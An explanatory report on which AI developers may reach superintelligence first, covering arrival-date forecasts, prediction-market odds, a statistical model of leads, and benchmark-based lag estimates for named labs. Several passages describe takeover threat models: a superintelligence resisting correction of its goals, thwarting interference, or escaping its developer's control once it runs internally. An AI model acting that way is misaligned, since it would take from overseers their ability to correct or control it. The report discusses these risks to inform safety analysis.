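# Who reaches superintelligence first: leading AI developers, their followers, and which arrival date matters for safety

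## What does it mean for one developer to reach superintelligence first?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built it yet, but a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, are trying to build it or something close to it. They started at different times and with different resources, so they will probably not all succeed at the same time, if they succeed at all. The gaps between their arrival dates could affect how careful each company is and who controls the result. People who work on AI safety disagree about which company's date deserves the most attention.

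In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early definition of superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it was good only at chess. The scientific community achieves things that no single person could, but it does not qualify either because it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar, is AI that matches capable humans across most intellectual work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend, including when it could do otherwise.

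People fear an unaligned superintelligence because a system that out-thinks every human could also out-plan any attempt to correct it, so a mistake in its goals might be permanent. Bostrom imagines a well-meaning team that mistakenly builds a machine whose top goal is to manufacture paperclips, and the machine converts first the Earth and then parts of space into factories. The machine would not repair its own goal, since an agent that wants X can see that switching to Y makes X less likely. Bostrom restricts this last step to systems with a definite, explicit top goal, and it is not obvious that today's language models have one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, also cautions that a superintelligence would not be omnipotent. Still, some of the people building the technology share the worry. Writing as head of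 Microsoft's AI division, Suleyman says in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that nobody he has met, developer or safety researcher, has a reassuring answer to how one would contain or align a system that keeps getting smarter than people.

### Arrival dates, leads and gaps

The leader is the developer with the most capable AI at a given time, counting systems that it has not released. A follower is any developer behind the leader that is trying to reach the same capability. A developer's arrival date is the date on which it first has a system above some stated capability threshold. Write T_L for the leader's arrival date and T_F for the follower's. The lead is then

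lead = T_F − T_L,

in months. If the leader crosses the threshold in March and the follower in September of the same year, the lead is six months. Should a follower overtake before anyone has crossed, the two swap names, so the lead never comes out negative. There are several followers, each with its own T_F, and the nearest of them need not be the least careful.

A lead is measured in time, while a capability gap is a difference in ability at one moment. Suppose two developers progress along the same curve, with the follower six months behind. If C(t) is the leader's capability in month t, the follower's is C(t − 6). The follower crosses every threshold six months after the leader, so the lead is always six months. The gap is C(t) − C(t − 6), which depends on how steep the curve is. If capability rises by 2 points a month on some scale, the gap is 12 points. If progress speeds up to 10 points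 a month, the gap grows to 60 points once both developers are on the steeper stretch. If progress stalls for long enough, the gap closes.

The same conversion applies to effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly factors (1.5 for better chips, 2.5 for more spending on chips, and 3 for better algorithms), get 11.25 and round down. If two developers both grew at that rate and one was six months behind, the leader would always have √10, or about 3.2, times the follower's effective compute. If both grew a hundredfold a year, the same six-month lag would be a tenfold gap. A widening gap in effective compute is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the follower will arrive any later.

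### Across which line?

Subtracting T_L from T_F only makes sense if both dates refer to the same threshold, and the usual terms do not specify one. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports of an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that uses a different test, whether AI systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could pass either test years before the other. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) separates weak AGI, at about average human level, from full AGI, which does roughly all human intellectual tasks at expert level or beyond. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises a finer scale by Morris and colleagues, on which a "competent" system reaches at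 least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody.

If one company announces a virtuoso-level system in January and a rival announces an expert-level system in March, the rival may be a year behind rather than two months, because it has not yet reached virtuoso level.

"Superintelligence" is hardly better defined. Bostrom compares the machine with the best individual brains, whereas Genewein and colleagues compare it with large organisations of people, which is presumably a harder test. Two of the largest companies in the field have also added their own adjectives to the term. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a July 2025 letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says the company aims to give everyone an AI that helps them pursue their own goals. He contrasts this with using superintelligence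 centrally to automate all valuable work. His aim concerns whom the AI should serve and doesn't set a level of ability.

Microsoft's stated aim is "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman describes as AI that works within limits, serves people, and tends to be domain-specific. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman expects a medical superintelligence within a few years. His evidence is a Microsoft system that, on the company's own account, solved 85% of the diagnostic case challenges in a medical journal, compared with about 20% at best for human doctors. By Bostrom's standard, a medical superintelligence would not qualify as superintelligence because, like Deep Blue, it would excel in only one domain. Microsoft could therefore achieve part of what it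 calls superintelligence without reaching the general superintelligence whose arrival date this report considers.

### First to train, use, announce or release

Even if everyone agreed on a threshold for superintelligence, the "first" developer to reach it could be the first to train such a system, use it internally, announce it or release it. These events can be months apart. Outlook Business' *Project Avocado & Mango* reports that at Davos in January 2026, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, called the first models from the company's new Superintelligence Labs "very good" but not yet fit for release. He did not name them, but earlier press reports had mentioned a text model code-named Avocado. Japan Today's *Meta releases first new AI model since shaking up team* (2026) reports that Meta released a model called Muse Spark on 8 April, at first only in the United States. Business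 Novinite's *Meta разработи първия си AI модел за 14 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian article that draws on Business Insider, says Muse Spark's internal name was Avocado. If that is right and Avocado was among the models Bosworth described, Meta had Muse Spark in some form more than two months before releasing it.

Microsoft announced a model called MAI-Base-2 before it was finished. Pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data, ran for 38 days in August and September 2026, and Microsoft announced the result on 15 October. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), later adjustments were still under way.

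A release can also be partial. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, announced two models. Outside developers could build on the basic model immediately. The stronger model, Muse Wonder Full, was available only to subscribers of Meta's coding product, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Launches Muse Wonder & Muse Wonder Full Advanced AI Models*.

Which event matters depends on the risk. Misuse by outsiders mostly begins when a system is released or stolen. But a system could escape its developer's control from the day it first runs inside the company, and the company could also put it to work on its successor from that day. An arrival date therefore marks when a developer has the system, whether or not anyone else knows. Outsiders, however, see announcements and releases. If the leader has its system in January and releases it in July, while the follower has one in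 April and releases it in June, the leader is three months ahead, but the follower appears to the public to have won by a month.

### The developers

According to *Leading AI companies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, a handful of companies and laboratories have developed the most powerful AI systems in the world. The table lists the main candidates for leader and follower.

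| Developer | What it is | Recent role |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Maker of ChatGPT and the GPT models | At or near the front |
| Anthropic | Maker of Claude; former OpenAI staff founded it | At or near the front |
| Google DeepMind | Google's AI laboratory, maker of Gemini | At or near the front; trains on Google's own chips |
| Meta | Owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp | Follower that rebuilt its AI work from 2025 and now makes the Muse models |
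| xAI | Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX; maker of Grok | Late entrant that builds its own models and data centres |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud company | Shareholder, cloud partner and licensee of OpenAI; now trains its own large models too |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud company | Investor in Anthropic and supplier of its computing power; also makes its own models and chips |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Chinese developers | Followers that release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run |

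The roles of leader and follower are not permanent. Meta's previous model family, Llama 4, had fallen behind its rivals, and Zuckerberg responded by hiring Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI to run a new laboratory and recruiting from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) says that over the next fourteen months Meta went from rebuilding foundations to "pushing the frontier". This is Meta's assessment of itself, but a follower with its resources can clearly afford to try again after a failed generation of models.

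The first of those resources is money. Meta plans to spend over $600 billion in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Much of the money in such plans goes to chips and the buildings that house them. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes the gigawatt-scale computing cluster behind the Muse models. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The completed cluster should hold around a million graphics processors, the chips that train AI, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*, and Meta has already used the first stage to train Muse Wonder.

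A large technology firm also has customers before it has a good model. Meta can put a new system into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and Microsoft has begun to put its own models into Excel and Outlook. These products also hold data about what people do and want, which a start-up would have to gather from scratch. Specialised laboratories can spend heavily too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. But a large firm can pay from the profits of an older business, while a laboratory depends more on investors and on selling its latest model.

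Microsoft is following OpenAI, but it is also OpenAI's business partner and has some access to its technical information. Goldman and Kahn's *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025) reported that the companies' deal had long limited what Suleyman's group could do. Microsoft renegotiated the deal and then set up a superintelligence team in November 2025, which Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted as a sign that the company meant to catch up. Ali Farhadi, who now leads the team, describes self-sufficiency as its long-term mission in an interview in Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). But Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. According to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*, Suleyman told employees in October 2026 that Microsoft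 had privately compared its new model with OpenAI's, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models.

### Whose date matters for safety?

One claim is that safety depends mainly on T_L, the date the leader reaches superintelligence. One reason, from Bostrom, is that the first superintelligence might be unrivalled and able to thwart any attempt to interfere with it, and that the step up from human-level AI might take days rather than years. If that is right, the leader's system will have determined the outcome, good or bad, before a follower six months behind arrives, so T_L is the deadline for solving alignment.

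The opposing claim is that safety depends mainly on T_F, because a careful leader may keep its system under control while a less careful or less prepared follower does not. Suleyman raises a similar concern, describing a collective action problem in which less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely.

T_F is T_L plus the lead, so anyone defending either claim needs to say what stays fixed. If every developer slows down by six months, both dates move six months later and the lead stays the same. If only the leader slows down by six months and the follower carries on as before, T_F stays the same and the lead shrinks by six months, perhaps to nothing. But if the follower progresses largely by copying the leader, slowing the leader delays T_F too.

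## When is superintelligence expected, and which developer is expected to get there first?

Nearly all published forecasts are about T_L, the leader's arrival date, whoever the leader is. Hardly anyone publishes a date for a named follower, so estimating T_F usually means adding a guess at the lead to a forecast of T_L. A separate, much smaller set of forecasts is about which developer will be first.

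### Forecasts of the first arrival

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that forecasts AI progress, publishes some of the most detailed dates and has changed them several times. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was the group's single most likely year, though many readers took it for the central estimate. The group's medians, the dates by which the event was as likely as not to have happened, were somewhat later. The group then pushed its dates back further, and The Independent reported in January 2026 (*AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*) that the group's new model put superintelligence at 2034. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, told the Irish Examiner (*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*) that many others had also pushed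 their dates back over the past year as they saw how uneven AI performance was.

By April the group had reversed direction. Its main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) used the trend in task length to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now thought that task length was doubling every 4 months rather than every 5.5, and he cut the task length an Automated Coder would have to manage, at 80% reliability, from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, dividing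 the requirement by three saves about six months (log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings), so a good part of the revision came from his judgement about what should count as an Automated Coder.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded in August that it was unclear what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length does. They preferred uplift, which is how many times as fast software engineers at the leading companies work with AI as without it. They estimated how long (uplift − 1) takes to double and extended that trend to an Automated Coder's level. If engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI, (uplift − 1) is 0.5. One doubling would make them 2 times as fast as they would be without AI, and a second would make them 3 times as fast. The new method made the forecast dates only slightly earlier. In October, Kokotajlo still put the chance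 of superintelligence by 2029 at about 50%, according to *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü.

The large change in forecasts came in November. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded, on 5 November, that its models were improving on well-specified tests very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's own median for this had been around 2030, as the AI commentator Zvi notes in *Quickly, There's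 No Time*. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" would arrive before 2028. This means AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is closer to superintelligence than the Superhuman AI Researcher is.

The group estimated these dates in several ways. A straight-line extension of recent progress in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good ideas and experiments, gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own uplift gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the simulated histories from its older model that matched METR's estimate of the speed-up, it got February 2027.

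Most of these results depend on data from a single company, so they confirm one another less than they appear to. Anthropic also removed the most important evidence from METR's public report, saying that it could help competitors. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a probability of under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one the group now inferred. That is a good reason to revise the model, but also a reason not to trust the revised version very much.

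Other forecasters drew similar conclusions from METR's report. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if each speed-up helps produce the next. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation and has not seen the full report. Before METR published, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, had estimated that superintelligence was a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported on 19 November that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. This is still a minority view. Even in the AI safety community, according to Mother Jones, most people think the extreme risks are more likely to be a few years away than a few months. Zvi gives the Superhuman AI Researcher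 a somewhat less than 50% chance of arriving in 2027, and criticises people for treating full superintelligence in that year as the baseline rather than only a possibility.

On 26 October 2026, before METR's report, roughly 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI system in September 2027. About 1,900 expected the first general AI system in November 2030, with a displayed range from March 2028 to October 2036. In June, the estimate for general AI had been December 2032, about two years later. Another 357 people estimated that superintelligence would arrive 28 months after weakly general AI, with a range from 8 to 117 months.

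Adding 28 months to September 2027 puts superintelligence around January 2030, ten months before Metaculus's median date for AGI. Medians don't add up exactly, and different people answered the different questions, but superintelligence can't come before AGI. The Metaculus dates are probably accurate only to within a few years.

Developers have made their own forecasts. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected that forecast to be clearly wrong by the middle of that year. OpenAI says it will automate its research and development in 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that AI could outperform people in nearly all cognitive fields by the end of the decade, and Elon Musk expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by about 2030, according to the Romanian article *Anul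 în care inteligența artificială va prelua controlul planetei*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang wrote in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving", though he gave no date. Companies that raise money on the promise of superintelligence have an obvious reason to predict it soon, but their forecasts still deserve attention because they see models that nobody else sees.

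The longest forecasts come from older surveys of people outside the companies. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* cites a survey in which the median expert gave AI a 50% chance of automating all human jobs by 2116. But cautious forecasts by outsiders have also been wrong. Superforecasters, people with unusually good results in forecasting tournaments, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025, as *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* recounts.

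### Why the dates differ by so much

Different definitions account for a large part of the spread. On the same day, and with crowds of nearly the same size, Metaculus's forecast for "weakly" general AI was 38 months earlier than its forecast for general AI. The survey date of 2116 is for automating every job, presumably including plumbing and nursing, whereas a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to do AI research, so someone could consistently believe in both 2027 and 2116.

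People also forecast different events. Zvi distinguishes between when a system has certain abilities, when it affects the physical world, when humans can no longer change the outcome, and when a visible takeover happens. Lifland's fear that humanity may have lost control of its future within 3 to 12 months is about the third of these, not the arrival of superintelligence. Metaculus counts a system only once somebody has "devised, tested, and publicly announced" it, which may be well after the arrival date.

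Even when forecasters use the same definition, they disagree about how progress works. The methods in the AI Futures Project's November post give dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher that differ by about sixteen months, from February 2027 to mid-2028. The group and its critics disagree by more than that. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy. It uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. If that pattern holds, the early dates are wrong even under the forecasters' own definitions.

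METR's evidence comes from Anthropic, while Naam's comes mostly from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data. Both could be right if Anthropic has automated its research faster than the others, in which case the short forecasts would apply only to Anthropic. A simpler explanation for their disagreement is that METR measured performance on well-specified tests and Naam looked at ordinary work. It's hard to choose between these explanations without the evidence Anthropic withheld. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* also reports doubts from staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some objected to the redactions, and some thought Anthropic's progress came from its even faster growth in spending on computing.

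The AI Futures Project's November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it estimates how soon superintelligence could arrive if developers keep pushing. An unconditional forecast has to include the possibility that governments or companies stop them. The effect could be large, since a plan for international regulation proposed by Kokotajlo's group would delay superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040. But a possible slowdown changes the forecast only in proportion to how likely it is. In June 2026, 110 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 5% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty limiting AGI before 2030. If they are right, international agreement adds little to the median date, though smaller pauses by companies or by one government are likelier and could still add months.

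The choice of definition can move a forecast by three years or by many decades. The choice of model can move it by a year or two among people who broadly agree, and by more among people who don't. The condition attached to a forecast can move it by zero to ten years, depending on politics. New evidence can move a forecast as far as any of these. METR's report, for example, was the biggest single reason that Lifland's median moved by about three years.

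### Forecasts of which developer is first

Far fewer people have forecast who will get there first than when. By late October 2026, 98 people had answered Metaculus's question about who will develop the first AGI, about a twentieth of the number who had forecast the date of general AI. About 60 traders have bet play money on Manifold's market *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?* The table gives the odds at four points in time.

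| Date | Site | Forecasters | Alphabet (Google) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Manifold | 51 | 20% | 31% | 16% |
| November 2025 | Manifold | 60 | 24% | 29% | 12% |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 61 | 35% | 22% | 18% |
| June 2026 | Metaculus | 78 | 33% | 22% | 26% |

Anthropic's odds on Metaculus rose by nearly nine percentage points between November 2025 and June 2026, passing OpenAI's, while Alphabet's fell by only two. Most of Anthropic's gain came from developers outside the top three, whose combined chance fell from about 26% to 19%. The June odds predate METR's report on Anthropic, which might well have changed them again.

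The two sites had different favourites in November 2025, perhaps partly because of the wording. Manifold counts OpenAI and Microsoft as one entry, and its question is who will *reveal* AGI, which favours a company that announces things early. If nobody has built AGI by 2030, the market pays out on whoever has made the most progress, so it is partly a bet on who will be ahead then. The Information reported, apparently in late 2025, that two other Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to develop AGI first.

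Traders in the Manifold market gave late entrants a small chance of reaching superintelligence first. Meta's probability rose from 1.2% to 6% between April and November 2025, while that of Musk's companies fell from 12% to 10%. Traders also gave a 9% chance to a government or a coalition of governments.

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* ranks five companies on five inputs: model quality, data, computing power, talent, and automation of research. The ranking is about who will have the best AI at the end of 2026, which is not the same as who will reach AGI first. Google has the best average rank at 2.0, ahead of Anthropic at 2.6, OpenAI at 2.8, Meta at 3.6 and xAI at 4.0. Google ranks first on data and computing power, while Anthropic ranks last on those two inputs and first on the other three.

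The author nonetheless picks Anthropic, because he thinks talent and research automation matter more than the other inputs. Anthropic overtakes Google in the ranking once those two inputs count 1.75 times as much as each of the others, so which company ranks first depends on a fairly small difference of opinion about what drives progress. The ranking is also one person's judgement from early 2026, when Meta's most recent models were the disappointing Llama 4 family.

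All of these forecasts put each developer's chance of reaching superintelligence first below 40%, so someone other than the favourite will probably get there first.

### The shared part of the date and the developer's own part

The date of superintelligence is uncertain by years or decades, even though the gaps between the leading companies are probably a matter of months, because much of what could delay superintelligence would delay every developer. A shortage of advanced chips would hold up all the companies that buy them, and an industry-wide law would slow them all. If current methods need an idea that nobody has had yet, every developer has to wait for it. Other factors affect a single developer, such as its funding, its staff, a failed training run or a decision to spend more time on safety.

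Call today's leader A and today's follower B, and write each arrival date as a shared part S plus a part of the developer's own:

T_A = S + a

T_B = S + b

The difference between the dates is D = T_B − T_A = b − a, because the shared part cancels. The shared part affects when superintelligence arrives but, on these assumptions, not who gets there first or by how much.

Suppose B trails A by 6 months on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 8 months and follows a normal distribution. B arrives first if D is below zero. Zero is 6/8 = 0.75 standard deviations below the average, so

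P(B first) = Φ(−0.75) ≈ 0.23,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 23% if the shared part is uncertain by one year, and it is still 23% if the shared part is uncertain by ten.

It is easy to overstate B's chance of arriving first by treating the two arrival dates as independent. Suppose the parts of the uncertainty specific to each developer are independent and equally large, which makes the standard deviation of each about 5.7 months. If the shared part has a standard deviation of one year, each arrival date has a standard deviation of about 13 months, and treating the dates as independent would put B's chance at 37%. If the shared part has a standard deviation of ten years, the same mistake gives 49%. A person who says "nobody knows when this will happen, so anybody could be first" is making this mistake.

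The calculation also gives the winner's average lead, which is about 8 months in this example. That is longer than the 6 months by which B trails today, because B may also win by several months if it overtakes.

The odds of who gets there first are a poor guide to the margin. The June odds on Metaculus imply about a 56% chance that Alphabet is first, given that either Alphabet or Anthropic is. If the gap between their arrival dates has a standard deviation of 8 months, that corresponds very roughly to an expected lead of one month for Alphabet. The forecasters could be fairly confident that the race is close and still have no idea whether it ends in 2027 or 2040.

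The distinction also affects how to read new evidence. METR's finding about Anthropic led to earlier forecasts for the whole field. If the other developers are getting the same help from their own AI systems, the finding belongs in S, and each developer's odds of being first should hardly change. If Anthropic is getting more help than the others, some of the finding belongs in Anthropic's own part, and its chance of being first should also rise.

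### What would break the calculation

The difference between A and B is probably more uncertain when the wait is longer, although the example assumes it is equally uncertain either way. Over a longer wait, companies have more chances to hire well, waste money or change strategy. If such events accumulate at random, the standard deviation of the difference grows with the square root of the time. A standard deviation of 8 months for a two-year wait would become 16 months for an eight-year wait, and B's chance of being first would rise from 23% to 35%. A ranking of today's companies is therefore much more informative if superintelligence is close. By the same reasoning, a late entrant with a lot of money should prefer a long race.

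A new method that only one developer finds would also change the odds. Ideas usually belong in the shared part because they spread through publications and people who change jobs, but a method that a developer keeps secret is a private input. Suppose B has a one-in-ten chance of finding a method that saves it twelve months and that A does not learn of. If it does, B goes from 6 months behind to 6 months ahead on average and wins 77% of the time. Overall, B's chance of winning rises from 23% to 28%. A normal distribution is a poor model of such events because they are rare and large.

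Theft has a different effect because it makes the follower's date depend on the leader's. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model itself. The follower can't steal the recipe before the leader has developed it, so theft shortens the lead without letting the follower arrive first. A single average and standard deviation for D wouldn't capture this.

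The effect of a halt on the odds depends on whom it covers. If every developer stops for a year, S grows by twelve months and B still has a 23% chance. If a government stops A for a year and leaves B alone, B's chance rises to 77%. This is why the AI Futures Project asks for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Anyone who forecasts which developer will be first is therefore also forecasting politics, even if they have not thought about it.

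The formula still holds when developers make progress in secret, but outsiders may put the wrong numbers into it. They usually estimate A's 6-month lead from public models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR's evidence included test scores for three internal Anthropic models better than any that the public had seen. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times. If A has an unreleased system that puts it another 6 months ahead, B trails by 12 months and B's true chance of getting there first is 7%. If B has the hidden system instead and has already caught up, its chance is 50%. An outsider who sees only the released models would estimate 23% in both cases.

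## How far behind the leaders are the followers now?

Most estimates from 2026 put the strongest followers one to seven months behind the best released models. Researchers make these estimates by comparing models' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, and converting the difference into time. Much of the range comes from differences in method. The estimates apply only to current models, because nobody can measure a lead in reaching superintelligence before a developer has reached it.

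### Turning a score gap into months

Many of the estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI gives each model by combining its results on dozens of benchmarks. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains how it works. Each model m has one underlying capability, C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, a_b. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

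score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A steep slope means the benchmark separates models of similar capability well. Epoch picks the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the results, so it can compare two models that were not tested on exactly the same benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

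The frontier is the highest score of any model released up to a given date. To find a follower's lag, look up when the frontier stood where the follower stands now, and count the months since then. A shortcut is to divide the score gap by the frontier's speed. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a follower that is 5 points behind has a lag of about

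5 / 15 × 12 = 4 months.

A later estimate by Epoch AI, 14 points a year since September 2024, gives 4.3 months.

The shortcut overstates the lag when the frontier has just jumped. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra held the previous record, 169. The shortcut put OpenAI four months behind, but the frontier had reached 169 only in September, so looking up the date gives a lag of about two months.

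Both methods measure a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. scaling01 contrasts this with a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The lead, T_F − T_L, is a forward-looking gap at a threshold that nobody has reached yet. Suppose the leader has been gaining 15 points a year, and a follower 5 points behind gains 12. The backward-looking gap is 4 months, but the follower will need 5 months to reach the leader's present level. The two gaps are equal only if the follower improves over that range as fast as the leader did.

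### Each developer's record

The table applies the conversion to eight developers from spring 2024 to February 2026. It measures lags from a straight line through the frontier, so a developer ahead of the line has a negative lag.

| Developer | Smallest lag, in months | Largest lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (December 2024) | 5.7 (September 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
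| xAI | 1.0 (July 2025) | 11.5 (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (February 2025) | 7.1 (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (January 2025) | 11.9 (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (July 2025) | 10.0 (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (July 2024) | 17.8 (February 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (July 2024) | 19.5 (February 2026) |

A developer's lag grows by a month every month between releases, then drops suddenly when it releases a better model. Google's smallest and largest lags both date from May 2024, and Anthropic's both date from February 2025, because each company released a strong model after months without one. A developer's lag on a given day therefore depends heavily on where it is in its release cycle.

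Meta is the extreme case. Its lag of 19.5 months was measured just before it released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. Epoch AI scored Muse Spark at 155, a level Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had reached on 5 February, which put Meta two months behind. That one release cut Meta's measured lag by more than a year, so a prediction of its arrival date based on the earlier figure would have been badly wrong.

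### Where the large followers stand, and what they promised

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models on its own index, put Claude Opus 5.5 first on 27 October with 58 points. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. Google was closer on the ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, 3 points below the best models at the time. That is a lag of 2.4 months by the shortcut. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in early September, scored 157, almost ten months behind the same leaders.

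Google then apparently led briefly, at least on Artificial Analysis's index. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the index in November by passing another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon.

This counted against a July 2026 forecast by the consultancy SemiAnalysis that Meta would pass Google in frontier AI within six months, which the Chinese journalist 卜 reported in *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌，与OpenAI、Anthropic形成三足鼎立*. SemiAnalysis expected Meta to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic in computing power by the end of the year, and noted that Meta had moved 3,000 engineers to building training environments for its models. It argued that how fast a company was improving mattered more than its current benchmark scores.

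The six months end in January 2027, and by early December the forecast looked unlikely to come true. Around the time of the prediction, Alexandr Wang told Meta's employees that an upcoming model had caught up with GPT-5.5, according to Mint. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, so even on Wang's account Meta was more than two months behind. Meta released Muse Wonder on 12 October, but two weeks later Meta had no model in Artificial Analysis's top six. Either Muse Wonder scored below Google's model or Artificial Analysis had not yet tested it. Meta's November release, Muse Ember, was a very cheap model for repetitive tasks and did not compete for first place. SemiAnalysis could still be right about Meta's rate of improvement over a longer period, but that was one consultancy's judgement, and it underestimated how fast Google would improve.

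Elon Musk made a bolder promise in September 2026, claiming that his company would be in "pole position" in about six months, around March 2027. The company's Grok 4.6, released on 12 August, had matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one index, according to iClarified's *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6, Matching GPT-5.6 Sol on AI Index* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol was then about a month old.

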